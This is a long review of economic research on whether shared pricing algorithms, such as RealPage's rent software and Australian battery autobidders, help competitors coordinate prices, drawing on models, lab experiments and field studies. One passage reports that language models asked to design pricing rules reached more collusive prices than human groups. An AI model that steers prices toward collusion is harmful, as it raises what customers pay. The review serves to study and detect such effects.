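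Hickok also simulated sellers that use self-learning pricing algorithms. Informative recommendations reduced average consumer surplus by 31%. The recommendations helped the algorithms match prices to demand but also made their pricing less competitive, which nearly doubled the loss to customers.

Hickok's model assumes that sellers can rely on the marketplace to reveal information in the way it has committed to. INFORMS's *New Study Explores Why E-Commerce Platforms Sometimes Invite—Not Restrict—Third-Party Marketplace Analytics* describes research that drops this assumption. A marketplace can overstate demand so that sellers raise their prices and the marketplace earns more commission. Sellers cannot check the algorithm, and those who suspect that it overstates demand may stop using the marketplace's advice.

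A firm may also be unsure what its rivals will do, even if it understands demand perfectly. In *Platform-Enabled Algorithmic Pricing*, Ichihashi models sellers of identical products who can either post a single price themselves or join a platform and let its algorithm set their prices. The platform can profit by designing an algorithm that attracts sellers and stifles competition outside the platform. Customers would be better off if the algorithm could not use data about them. Harrington and Ortner's finding that average prices stay competitive therefore applies to providers that charge a flat fee for better forecasts, and does not extend to every company that sets prices for competitors.

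### What people do with recommended prices

The firms in these models calculate exactly what is best for them. Several research teams have instead given real people algorithmic advice designed to raise their joint profits. Because the researchers chose the advice, the experiments can show whether it would work but not whether a provider would want to give it.

In *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, Hunold and Werner (2025) had 162 participants play sellers in groups of three at a laboratory in Düsseldorf. Each seller chose a price from 1 to 10, and the cheapest won all the customers. A third of the participants received no advice. Another third received advice from a strict algorithm, which recommended 10 to everyone in the group and, if anyone charged something else, recommended 1 for the next three rounds. The rest received advice from a softer algorithm, which responded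 to undercutting by recommending the lowest price from the previous round.

Neither algorithm raised average prices, and the softer one lowered them. Participants paid attention to the advice, but when advised to charge 10, they charged about 3.5 less on average. Average prices also varied more with the strict algorithm, ranging from 1.45 to 7.96 across sets of participants, compared with 2.62 to 4.94 without advice. Each version had only six sets, too few to rule out a moderate effect on the average price.

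Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, let some participants choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. They put 300 participants in pairs, with customers willing to pay at most 4. The algorithm had learned in simulations to charge 4 and to punish undercutting for one round. One group could hand all their pricing over to it for a whole game, a second could use it as an adviser and override it, and a third had no algorithm.

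In the fifth and last game, the average market price was 3.12 without an algorithm, about 2.7 where people could delegate pricing to it and about 2.2 where they could override it. When both sellers delegated, the price was always 4, but after the first game only about a quarter of the pairs in the delegation group did this. In about half, only one seller delegated, and prices were lower. More people adopted the algorithm when they could override it, but they undercut its recommendations.

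Advice has worked better when people choose how much to produce. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, put 129 people into groups of three for 25 rounds. The price fell as the group produced more. The competitive output was 24.75 units each, and 16.5 would have maximised joint profit. In one condition, each participant received individual advice that the researchers had secretly lowered by 8.25 units.

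By the end, those participants were each producing about 21.5 units, compared with about 25 for people who received unbiased individual advice and almost 28 for people who received none. They earned significantly more than those without advice, but their advantage over those with unbiased advice could have been due to chance. They never saw one another's recommendations and did not know the advice was biased, so biased advice can reduce competition even when its users have no common figure to coordinate on.

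Many online sellers use simpler software that lets them build their own pricing rules. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, gave 966 people a dashboard modelled on these products. Each person chose a starting price between 2 and 10, one rule for when they were winning the customer and another for when they were losing. The rules ran against those of one opponent for 50 periods, and the pair played five of these games, revising their rules between games.

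The average price was 3.43 with the plain dashboard. A short message warning against price wars raised it by 0.70. The largest increase, 1.85, came from a message recommending that both sellers start at 10 and match each other's price, together with a button that set up this rule in one click. About 40% of the rules in that group were of this type, compared with 8% on the plain dashboard. A neutral chatbot made no significant difference, and a chatbot that encouraged people to keep prices high added nothing to the effect of the written warning.

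These participants could not change their rules during a game. This may be why the suggestions worked better than the recommendations in the two earlier pricing experiments, where people could undercut from round to round or decline to use the algorithm. When language models designed the rules instead, the most collusive model, GLM-5 with reasoning on, reached higher prices than any human group.

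Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that independent software companies may want to discourage price wars because profitable clients keep their subscriptions. In Harrington's models, that holds only if the software makes clients more profitable than they would be without it. The experiment shows that a common provider adds to the effect of the advice itself. The researchers ran the rules people had designed for the first game with the one-click button against rules from the plain dashboard. Prices were 0.63 higher than when two plain-dashboard rules competed, about a third of the increase in the main experiment, where both sellers had seen the same suggestion.

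## Coordination or better pricing: the evidence from apartments and petrol stations

If rents rise after landlords adopt the same pricing software, the software may have helped them coordinate, or it may have helped each of them detect strong demand. Economists call this an identification problem, because two causes can produce the same pattern in the data. Suppose again that demand (a) in the invented market is 130 in half of all periods and 70 in the rest, and that every firm is in the same position.

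| How firms set prices | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Each firm has its own forecasts | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Common provider, no agreement | 55 | 25 | 40 |
| Common provider, agreement | 70 | 40 | 55 |

When demand is strong, any kind of software raises the price above 40. A study that covered only a boom could therefore find a large increase even if the firms had never coordinated. Slumps provide better evidence about forecasting because coordination alone never lowers a price. If firms with the software charge less than firms without it in a slump, the forecasts must be having an effect, although the firms may also be coordinating.

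### Harrington's test

In the table, only an agreement changes the average price. Harrington built a test on this difference, using the adoption rate, the share of competitors that use the same provider's algorithm. Adopters' average price rises with this rate if they have an agreement and otherwise stays at the competitive level.

| Adoption rate | Average price, agreement | Average price, no agreement | Price when demand is strong, no agreement |
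|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.7 | 40 | 48.6 |
| 50% | 46 | 40 | 50 |
| 75% | 50 | 40 | 52 |
| 100% | 55 | 40 | 55 |

The test requires data on which firms adopted the software and what they charged, across several markets or years. Harrington also considered comparing adopters' prices with non-adopters', but that comparison can mislead. If low-cost firms are more likely to adopt, a cartel of adopters might charge no more than the firms outside it.

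As the last column of the table shows, price swings grow with adoption even without an agreement. Data drawn mostly from strong periods would therefore show prices rising with the adoption rate, a false sign of an agreement. To avoid this, the data need to cover roughly the same mix of conditions that the provider used to design the algorithm.

Adoption may also depend on factors that affect prices directly, such as costs. If high-cost firms adopt first, average prices start high and fall as lower-cost firms adopt, which could hide an agreement. If high-cost firms adopt last, prices rise with adoption even without an agreement. The test also fails if every firm belongs to the cartel, including those that don't use the software, because the price is then the same at any adoption rate.

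A provider that knew about the test could deliberately flatten the relationship between adoption and the average price. Harrington expects this to weaken the test without defeating it, since the provider would lose some income by doing so. He also warns that other models may not support the test. One possible exception is a market where clients judge the software only by comparing their profits before and after buying it. The average price would then rise with adoption even without an agreement.

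### German petrol stations

Harrington treats a study of German petrol stations as proof that economists can run the test with public data. The stations must report their prices to a public database, but nobody publishes a list of those that use pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, so inferred adoption from structural breaks, which are sudden changes in how stations set prices.

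They looked for breaks in four aspects of each station's pricing: how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil, and how strongly it reacted to the local weather. For each one, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter of pricing software if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly around the summer of 2017, when trade publications suggest the software became widely available in Germany.

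Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, the owner of a station with good prospects might be more willing to pay for software, and the station's margins might have grown anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise affect its margin. A brand's headquarters may help to pay for new technology, and its decision has little to do with conditions at any one station. The instrument would fail if headquarters introduced another new pricing policy at the same time.

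The study used this method and found that adoption raised margins by about 15%, according to a summary by its co-authors Clark and Ershov (2023). A margin is the price minus the station's costs, so if a station earned 10 cents a litre, a 15% increase would add only 1.5 cents to the price.

The increase came from stations with local competitors. A station with no competitor nearby can benefit from better forecasts but has nobody to coordinate with, and the study found no increase in margins at such stations. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had.

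Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain this, because it should help a station even if its neighbour doesn't buy the software. Where all stations had adopted the software, each also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station has little reason to cut its price if doing so will win customers for only a few minutes.

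The evidence for softer competition is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence about shared providers is weak because the researchers could not see which company's software a station used. Harrington writes that one developer, a2i Systems, had many German customers, but two stations with software from different companies could also match each other's cuts within minutes. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol pricing software to find out how often neighbours share a provider. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand.

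### American apartments in the slump and the recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, identified which software landlords used from conference surveys, software companies' press releases and property managers' social media pages. They collected this information by hand and combined it with yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for 50 metropolitan areas. By the end, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments.

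Two programs dominated this market. RealPage sold YieldStar, and Rainmaker sold Lease Rent Options (LRO) until RealPage bought the program in December 2017. The share of apartments in the data whose managers used any pricing software grew from 2% in 2006 to 34% in 2019, and the 20 largest management companies had all adopted it. Figures disclosed by RealPage imply that its users managed about 4.2 million apartments nationally in 2023. That was a tenth of all rented homes but more than 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 apartments.

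Managers reportedly accepted 80–90% of RealPage's recommendations. The government puts a similar share of rents within 5% of the recommendation, but only about half as many within 1%, so "accepted" may include recommendations that managers changed slightly.

The data record each building's management company only as of 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim assume that the same company managed the building all along, so they count some buildings as adopters too early. They argue that this reduces the measured difference between adopters and non-adopters and makes coordination harder to detect.

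They first compared adopters with non-adopters of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. In 2009, during the recession, adopters charged nearly 4% less. In 2015, during the recovery, they charged nearly 3% more, and their occupancy rate was about 0.7 percentage points lower. Adopters' rents also fell further below non-adopters' in cities where unemployment rose more. They then used the management company's exposure to the software in other cities as an instrument and found the same pattern in rents.

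The lower rents of 2009 are good evidence that the software helped landlords respond to demand. Responsive landlords should also have filled more apartments that year, but only one of the three statistical methods detected a clear increase in occupancy. The higher rents of 2015 don't help separate the explanations, because forecasts and coordination would both have produced them.

### Rents rise and occupancy falls

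Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing adopters in different neighbourhoods of the same city, much as Harrington's test requires, but they also used data on occupancy. If the software only makes landlords more responsive, adopters' rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as adoption spreads. In a recovery, for instance, fewer landlords are left charging outdated low rents, so adopters can charge more and find more tenants. If adopters coordinate, their rents should rise and their occupancy should fall.

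They found the second pattern. Their estimates imply that when the share of apartments priced by YieldStar in a census tract (a small statistical area) rises from 20% to 50%, YieldStar users charge about 1.2% more and their occupancy rate falls by 1.2 percentage points. For the same increase in LRO's share, LRO users charge 2.1% more and their occupancy rate falls by 1.7 points. The spread of one program had no clear effect on users of the other.

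Growing demand can't easily explain this, because it would fill apartments as well as raise rents. But rising costs could explain it if they rose quickly in neighbourhoods where the software was more widely used, because landlords there would charge more and accept more vacancies even without coordinating. The results are also weaker for larger postcode areas, where the estimated effects of YieldStar could be due to chance.

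### Testing for joint-profit pricing

When costs are hidden, an economist can use a conduct test to assess whether observed prices fit own-profit or joint-profit maximisation better. Suppose an economist studying the invented market knows prices, sales and how customers respond to prices, but doesn't know that each unit costs 10 to supply.

A competing firm loses two sales when it raises its price by a dollar, so its most profitable markup over cost, in dollars, is half the number of units it sells. When firms raise their prices together, each loses only one sale per dollar, so its most profitable markup equals the number of units it sells. Subtracting each markup from the price gives the cost each theory implies.

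| Demand (a) | Price | Units sold | Implied cost if firms compete | Implied cost if they coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 32.50 | 10 |
| 130 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 10 |

The economist can't tell from the first row alone whether the product is expensive to make and sold competitively, or cheap to make and sold by a cartel. Competition fits both rows only if costs happen to rise by 7.50 when demand does, whereas coordination fits both with no change in costs. If there is no reason for costs to follow demand, coordination is the better explanation.

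Calder-Wang and Kim applied this reasoning to ten cities. They first estimated a model of how renters choose among buildings, given the rent, the number of bedrooms, the building's age and quality, and the renters' income, age and family size. They estimated that a building loses about 3% of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1%. Coordination is profitable because all the buildings in the data would lose only 1.3% of their tenants if they raised their rents by 1% together.

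They then calculated the costs each theory implied and checked whether those costs moved with things that should affect only the markup, such as how many similar buildings competed nearby. They allowed costs to rise as a building filled up. The test shows which of two theories fits better, but both could be wrong.

A positive score favours coordination, and a score above 1.96 is unlikely to be due to chance. For 2009–2017, the score for full coordination among RealPage's users was 2.93 in the paper's text and 2.82 in its table. For LRO's users, it was 2.67 in the text and 2.21 in the table. All four scores are above 1.96, so the discrepancies don't change the result. The result also held when the researchers treated all the buildings run by the same management company as a single firm.

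For coordination between RealPage's users and LRO's before the merger, the score was only 0.46, so the test could not tell coordination from competition. For all users of the merged company in 2018–2019, full coordination scored 1.48, which is also inconclusive, though partial coordination still fitted significantly better than none.

The contrast between the programs is hard to explain by something that all large professional landlords have in common. Similar costs or habits, for example, would not obviously explain why the pattern appears among users of one program but not the other.

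### $25 or $53 a month

The paper estimates that coordination added an average of $24.90 a month to the markup on each adopter's apartment in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference six days later give $53, which also appears in the paper. The lower figure assumes that YieldStar's users coordinated among themselves and LRO's users did the same separately. The higher figure is the estimated increase if all the merged company's customers had coordinated as a single group.

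The lower figure fits the evidence better. RealPage says it kept the two programs' databases separate, the government also says in its complaint that the programs worked differently, and the conduct test gave no clear support for full coordination among all users. The slides present $53 as the average effect without explaining that it depends on a hypothetical.

| | Two separate groups | One combined group |
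|---|---|---|
| Extra markup per apartment per month | $24.90 | $53.10 |
| Share of the average rent of $1,798 | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Total for 4.2 million apartments per year | $1.3 billion | $2.7 billion |

The paper gives the yearly total for the lower figure as $1.5 billion, but its estimate of $105 million a month comes to $1.26 billion. Both totals apply an average from ten cities to the whole country. The effect also varied widely, with a quarter of local markets below $9 a month and another quarter above $36.

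Calder-Wang and Kim consider their estimate a lower bound because it leaves out landlords without the software, who can also charge more when adopters do. It is a lower bound only if their model describes adopters' behaviour correctly. The $25 is the difference between two calculated markups, and nobody has observed what the same apartments would have cost without coordination.

An older estimate of the cost, published by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers in December 2024, is much higher, at $70 a month for each affected apartment, or $3.8 billion in 2023. The Council assumed that landlords coordinated, based on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's research, and then used data for whole metropolitan areas to calculate what coordination would cost. Because the estimate is based on that assumption, it is not further evidence that coordination happened.

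### Joint-profit prices without a cartel

In their slides, the researchers describe the findings as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". They never saw the algorithms, and they list several ways prices could come to look coordinated. Someone could have written joint-profit maximisation into the code, learning algorithms could have arrived at it without being programmed to, or the software could have misestimated how renters respond to prices.

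A mistake of this last kind could easily occur in the invented market. Suppose the provider estimates demand from its clients' past prices and sales. Because the clients all use the same software, their prices have usually risen and fallen together, and each has lost only one sale for every dollar of increase. The software therefore estimates that a firm raising its price alone would also lose one sale per dollar, when it would really lose two. It then recommends 55, the joint-profit price that a cartel would charge, although the provider has no plan to coordinate its clients. A conduct test couldn't distinguish this mistake from deliberate coordination, but someone who could read the code might.

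Shared information also complicates the conduct test. The test compares two theories about what firms maximise, but software that pools data changes what firms know, which changes their prices even when they compete. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to work out which rents competing landlords could have charged whatever information they had. They use Bayes correlated equilibrium, which covers every outcome in which each firm does the best it can for itself given what it knows, so they don't have to specify what each firm knows.

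In the invented market, no firm maximising its own profit would charge more than 50, whatever information its software provided. That is its best price even when it is sure that demand is strong and that every rival is also charging 50. Good information might therefore explain a price of 45, but not one of 70.

This reasoning depends on knowing the cost. If the cost were 40 instead of 10, competing firms could charge 70 in strong periods. The researchers therefore use rents to calculate the range of costs that could explain them without collusion. If every cost in that range is implausible, the landlords must have been keeping rents up through the threat of future punishment. The study is a preliminary draft, and its abstract doesn't report whether plausible costs could explain American rents without collusion. But it does change what someone would need to show to establish coordination,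 because some rent increases that result from pooling data fall in what the researchers call a "gray zone".

### When competitors are nearly full

Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, argue that the economics of rental housing are different because a landlord with no vacancies can't take a competitor's tenants. In their model, renters arrive at random, stay for an uncertain time and leave. A landlord who lets an apartment cheaply now loses the chance to let it for more later. They calculated prices in three cases: when landlords know only their own occupancy, when they know everyone's, and when they maximise joint profit.

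They found that landlords gain less from coordinating as occupancy rises. Suppose each firm in the invented market can supply only 45 units. At the usual competitive price of 40, customers would want 60 units from each firm, so competing firms would charge 55, where customers want exactly 45. A cartel would charge the same. If each firm could supply 60 or more, a cartel would charge 15 more than competing firms.

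Doane, Froeb and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* to explain why estimates for apartments are so low. Citing Calder-Wang and Kim, they put the rent increase at about 1.5% and compare it with the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. Average apartment occupancy in the United States was 94.3% in February 2026, which they contrast with German petrol stations that can always serve another customer. The 28% increase in margins they quote for those stations comes from Assad and colleagues' working paper, not the published version.

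The argument is a good reason to doubt very large estimates. Calder-Wang and Kim let a building's costs rise as it fills, but renters in their demand model can choose any building, even a full one. The model may therefore overstate what landlords gain by coordinating. But a small effect isn't evidence that landlords competed, because cartels can form for small gains, and 1.4% of the rent on millions of apartments is a lot of money.

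Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol also found that sharing occupancy data can make competition more intense. A landlord who knows that a competitor has many empty apartments will cut rents in response, and the competitor will then cut its own. Better forecasts should also lower rents, because a landlord who is less uncertain about future demand has less reason to hold apartments empty in the hope of a higher-paying tenant.

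These results come from a calculated model, and the American data don't fit well with the last one, that software should raise occupancy. From 2012 onwards, Calder-Wang and Kim's main comparison shows adopters with lower occupancy than similar buildings, and the gap between rents and occupancy widened as more neighbours used the same program. Something must have outweighed the benefit of better forecasts. Froeb and Tschantz disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

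### Rents after bans and settlements

Bans offer a more direct test because they remove the software or its data from some cities and not others, but they are recent. The law firm Morgan Lewis' survey *Algorithmic rent pricing litigation expands under new state and local laws* (2026) dates San Francisco's ordinance to October 2024, San Diego's to June 2025 and Berkeley's to January 2026. New York's statewide ban took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025).

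The figures cited so far are simple changes in rents. The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026) reports that asking rents had risen 7.3% in a year in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco. Both cities have a severe shortage of homes, and these figures don't show how rents would have changed without the bans on pricing software. A useful study would compare buildings that had used the software with similar buildings that hadn't, before and after a ban, and repeat the comparison in cities that allowed the software.

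Even then, if a ban took away forecasts as well as coordination, rents in a booming city might fall because of either loss. In the invented market, firms that had competed with good forecasts would lower their price from 50 to 40 when demand was strong and raise it from 30 to 40 when demand was weak. Firms that had coordinated would lower theirs from 70 to 40 when demand was strong and leave it unchanged when demand was weak. A ban's effect on prices would therefore distinguish coordination from better forecasting more clearly in a slump than in a boom.

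RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice leaves the software in use but restricts it to competitors' data that are at least a year old. Doane and colleagues fear that this will weaken competition by preventing landlords from reacting to one another's vacancies. Some evidence from petrol stations suggests that restricting data can weaken competition. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which an antitrust settlement cut one firm off from detailed data on its competitors' prices. Competition softened and margins rose, because a firm that couldn't see its competitors' prices was in effect committed to its own. But the other firms kept their access, whereas RealPage's restrictions apply to all its clients.

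## How much concentration among providers matters

Competition authorities usually measure concentration by ownership. Their standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), adds up the squares of the owners' percentage market shares, so it is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. For ten equal sellers it is 10 × 10², or 1,000. The 2023 US Merger Guidelines call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

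Provider concentration is the degree to which a few providers' algorithms price most of the capacity or sales in a market. Suppose six of ten equal-sized sellers license the same pricing algorithm and the other four each write their own. Summing the squares of the algorithms' market shares, instead of the owners', gives 60² + 4 × 10², or 4,000. The ownership index doesn't measure provider concentration, because it stays at 1,000 however many sellers share an algorithm.

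The figure of 4,000 can also mislead. A provider that charges a flat fee doesn't collect its clients' profits, so it lacks the reason an owner has to stop its own shops competing with one another. If the invented market has ten firms and six use an algorithm that maximises each client's own profit, the average price is still 40. If the algorithm maximises the six clients' combined profit, they charge 47 and the others charge about 41.

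A better index would allow for both possibilities. Let λ be the weight that the profits of other sellers with the same provider carry in setting a seller's prices, from 0 (no weight) to 1 (the same weight as the seller's own profits). The six clients form 30 pairs (counting each pair in both directions), and each pair adds 10 × 10 × λ to the ownership index. The result is 1,000 + 3,000λ, which is 1,000 if the clients compete fully and 4,000 if they price as one firm. Company registers don't record λ, so economists have to estimate it from how sellers behave.

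### Shares of software and shares of homes

A provider's share also depends on what one counts. Estimates of RealPage's share of the American market range from 10% to more than 80%, and most of them could be correct at once.

| What is counted | RealPage's share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing software sold to landlords of ordinary apartments | At least 80% | Alleged by the Department of Justice, citing RealPage's own estimates |
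| The same, plus landlords who price by hand or with their own software | About 30% | RealPage's reply in court |
| Apartments in buildings with five or more homes, 2023 | Nearly 25% | Council of Economic Advisers, from RealPage's figures |
| All rented homes, 2023 | At least 10% | Council of Economic Advisers, from RealPage's figures |
| Apartments in particular local markets | 26% to over 80% | Alleged by the Department of Justice |

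The first row matters to a landlord shopping for software because it shows how few alternatives there are, while the last matters to a tenant because softer competition affects them only if it is among homes they might rent. In a brief defending its case, the Department of Justice (2025) used the software share to argue that RealPage had a monopoly and the local shares to argue that it could harm renters. Some of the local shares include landlords who only supply data, through a RealPage program for managing buildings. RealPage objected to including them because that program doesn't recommend rents.

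National figures hide a lot of local variation, and in some industries, such as German petrol retailing, even those are missing.

### Australian batteries

The most direct evidence on provider concentration comes from *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026), a study of 52 large batteries connected to the grid in eastern and southern Australia between April 2025 and February 2026.

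A grid battery charges around midday, when solar power makes electricity cheap, and sells in the evening. Every five minutes the market operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand, then pays all the accepted sellers the price of the last offer it accepted. Each battery offers its capacity in up to ten price bands. The owner must set the band prices the day before, but can move capacity between bands until shortly before the market clears. This is too fast and complicated to do by hand, so most owners leave it to autobidding software, which forecasts prices and submits the bids. Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely change those bids, though the data don't show this directly.

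Eschenbaum used company filings and public statements to link 42 of the batteries to 11 providers. Two systems, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two thirds of the capacity with a known provider.

| Region | Batteries with a known provider | Providers | Provider HHI | Largest provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 11 | 5 | 4,620 | Fluence, 63% |
| Queensland | 10 | 4 | 4,180 | Tesla, 59% |
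| Victoria | 12 | 5 | 4,140 | Tesla, 57% |
| South Australia | 9 | 7 | 2,010 | AGL, 29% |

AGL is an energy company that uses its own software, so its share reflects ownership rather than a shared provider. A high provider HHI is a sign of shared algorithms only where the largest provider has several independent clients.

Batteries with the same provider revised their bids at more similar times than batteries with different providers. Eschenbaum measured this similarity for pairs of batteries in the same region, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In July 2025 the market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region had stored. The score for pairs with the same provider then rose from 0.22 to 0.35, while the score for pairs with different providers stayed at about 0.04. The published data also helped the batteries work as intended, since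 their bids rose more when stored energy was scarce and fell more when it was plentiful.

None of this proves coordination. Eschenbaum shows mathematically that concentration among providers makes prices swing more even if every client maximises only its own profit, because clients of the same provider can expect one another to respond to the same forecast. Suppose that providers in the invented market disagree somewhat about demand, so that a provider forecasting demand 30 above average expects the others to forecast, on average, only 15 above. If they all forecast 30 above, the average price rises by 8.70 with ten equal providers, by 9 with three and by 10 with one. The price averages 40 over time in every case, but the bigger swings still harm customers.

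### Would the battery have earned more by selling?

Eschenbaum looked for coordination by checking whether batteries passed up sales that would have been profitable for their owners. Suppose a battery holds back some capacity by offering it just above the market price. Selling that capacity would earn the owner an extra $100, but it would also lower the price and cost other owners with the same software $120. An owner who cares only about its own profit should sell. Holding back makes sense only if the software weights each dollar the other owners would lose at 83 cents or more, so λ must be at least 0.83.

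Eschenbaum made 49,481 small changes of this kind to real bids from evening peaks and recalculated what would have happened after each one. The calculation used an open-source copy of the operator's market-clearing program, which typically reproduced the actual price to within 5 cents per megawatt-hour. (All amounts are in Australian dollars.) A battery that sells now has less to sell an hour later, so Eschenbaum also estimated what the stored energy would have been worth if the battery had kept it. Eschenbaum then found the value of λ that left the fewest and smallest unexplained sacrifices of profit.

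For both Tesla and Fluence, the best estimate of λ was above 0.75 and mostly at 1, the highest value the test allowed. The estimate was informative only when the provider ran roughly 30–70% of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. In those periods, each provider's offered capacity belonged to an average of 2.2 separate owners, and 83% of the profits that the batteries seemed to protect belonged to a different company. An analysis based on ownership would treat those companies as independent competitors.

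Below 30%, allowing for other owners' profits hardly improved the fit, and above 70% too few periods had more than one owner to test. Eschenbaum interprets the sharp rise at 30% as the threshold at which the behaviour begins, but it might instead be the point at which the test begins to detect it. When a provider's other clients sell little, a lower price costs them little, so counting their losses would explain little restraint even if the software always counted them in full. Eschenbaum argues that the data below 30% were sufficient to detect an improvement as large as the one above it, but the same conduct would probably produce a smaller improvement below 30%.

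The difference may not matter much to customers, because an agreement among a small share of firms barely raises prices. But it would matter to a regulator who treated 30% as a safe harbour, a share below which nobody needs to check what the software maximises. The 30% also refers to batteries alone. Gas and hydroelectric plants compete with batteries, so a provider's share of the whole electricity market is much smaller.

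Eschenbaum tested several other explanations:

- **Hidden costs.** Owners might have costs that the data don't show, such as wear on the battery. For Tesla, these would have to be at least $16 per megawatt-hour, and in two of the four ranges of market share no cost could explain the bids. Eschenbaum's benchmark for a plausible error is $11. The evidence for Fluence is weaker, with costs of $8 and $11 enough in two ranges, although the paper's conclusion says that every range exceeds the benchmark.
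- **Hindsight.** A bid can look foolish only because the price turned out differently from the forecast. That should affect early bids most, but the evidence of coordination was strongest in bids revised less than fifteen minutes before the market cleared and vanished in those made more than an hour before.
- **Coincidence.** A lower price hurts every battery that is selling, whoever's software it uses. Eschenbaum therefore built 500 placebo groups from batteries with different providers and owners, matched to the real groups in number and capacity. Counting the losses of a placebo group never explained the bids as well as counting the losses of the batteries that shared a provider.

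The method also passed a test with a known answer. An owner with several batteries should care about all of them equally, which means giving the others a weight of 1, and Eschenbaum estimated that weight at about 1.

The placebo groups are the most convincing of these checks, but they don't rule out a mistake in the software. If a provider's program overestimates later prices when its whole fleet is selling, all its clients will hold back too much at the same time, and this will show up in the test as concern for one another's profits. Even the best value of λ removed at most about a third of the unexplained sacrifices, as the test measures them, so something else was also affecting the bids. The study cannot show whether anyone at Tesla or Fluence intended the result, because Eschenbaum never saw their code.

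The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year, a small sum for a national electricity market. Tesla's clients account for $3.1 million of it and Fluence's for $2.4 million. Eschenbaum calculated this by changing one battery's bid at a time, which typically lowered the price by $1.28 per megawatt-hour. If all of a provider's clients had bid independently, the price would probably have fallen further. The cost may also grow, since batteries make up 46% of the projects waiting to connect to the grid.

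This August 2026 working paper, by a single author at a consulting firm, covers one unusual market and two providers. Its list of who used which software came from public sources and does not show when someone changed provider. Still, on one important point it is better evidence than economists have for apartments, because every bid is public and the rules that turn bids into prices are known exactly.

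### How a provider gets so large

The Department of Justice's description of RealPage may help explain why one provider tends to dominate the market. It described a "self-reinforcing feedback loop" in which landlords' data improve the recommendations, and better recommendations attract more landlords, who bring more data.

The loop probably weakens with each round, for statistical reasons. Suppose demand in the invented market has its usual standard deviation of 30, and each client's records give an estimate of current demand whose error also has a standard deviation of 30. The provider averages these estimates. The table shows how much a single firm could gain from the forecast if its rivals all charged 40.

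| Clients supplying data | Share of demand swings predicted | Gain per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56 |
| 4 | 80% | 90 |
| 9 | 90% | 101 |
| 99 | 99% | 111 |

Going from one client to nine adds 45 to the gain, and the next ninety clients add only 10. An entrant with a few clients would soon be almost as accurate as the market leader, provided that those clients' data were recent and relevant to the local market. Data on demand in Dallas last year are of little use for estimating demand in Seattle this week, and a provider with ninety-nine clients nationally may have only one or two in a given neighbourhood. Diminishing returns set in quickly for general patterns, such as how renters respond to price, and much more slowly for current local conditions.

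A small lead in performance may be enough for a provider to win, because the software is cheap compared with the rent. Bisnow's *RealPage Bought Rainmaker's LRO For $300M* reports that the LRO program had revenue of $36 million in 2016 and covered more than 1.5 million apartments, which is about $2 per apartment per month. RealPage told landlords that its own software would help them outperform competitors by 2–7%, and 2% of an average monthly rent of $1,798 is $36. A landlord who expected even a tenth of that gain, or $3.60, would have paid $2 for the software rather than use a free rival.

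This fits the government's account. In its brief, the Department of Justice alleges that competitors offered their products at half the price, a third of the price or nothing, and still often failed to win customers from RealPage. One landlord had talked of helping to develop an alternative, but two years later that product had less than 0.5% of the market. Another landlord's annual costs for RealPage's software rose by 400% over five years. RealPage staff called the company's data a "data moat" and compared products without such data to a Ferrari without an engine.

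Ordinary reluctance to change software could also explain these facts, and LRO's history suggests that a provider could compete without pooled data. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), LRO relied mainly on information that landlords typed in themselves. It still became RealPage's main competitor, and RealPage later bought it.

Clients might also prefer a large provider because it softens competition among them. But firms that don't sign up benefit from the higher prices too, so softer competition alone gives a firm little reason to join, unless the provider can convince the firm that the arrangement would collapse if it stayed out.

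### The claim that RealPage was an illegal monopoly

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. To win a monopolization claim under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the government has to prove that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept it through anticompetitive conduct rather than by having a better product. The government added such a claim to its case against RealPage, alongside the better-known claims about rents.

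RealPage replied that landlords could always set rents by hand, that its competitors could still sign up 11 million apartments, and that collecting data excludes nobody. It also said that no law stopped its rivals from collecting the same kind of data. The Department of Justice disagreed, arguing that pooling competing landlords' private data to price apartments was itself illegal, so a rival could match RealPage only by breaking the law too.

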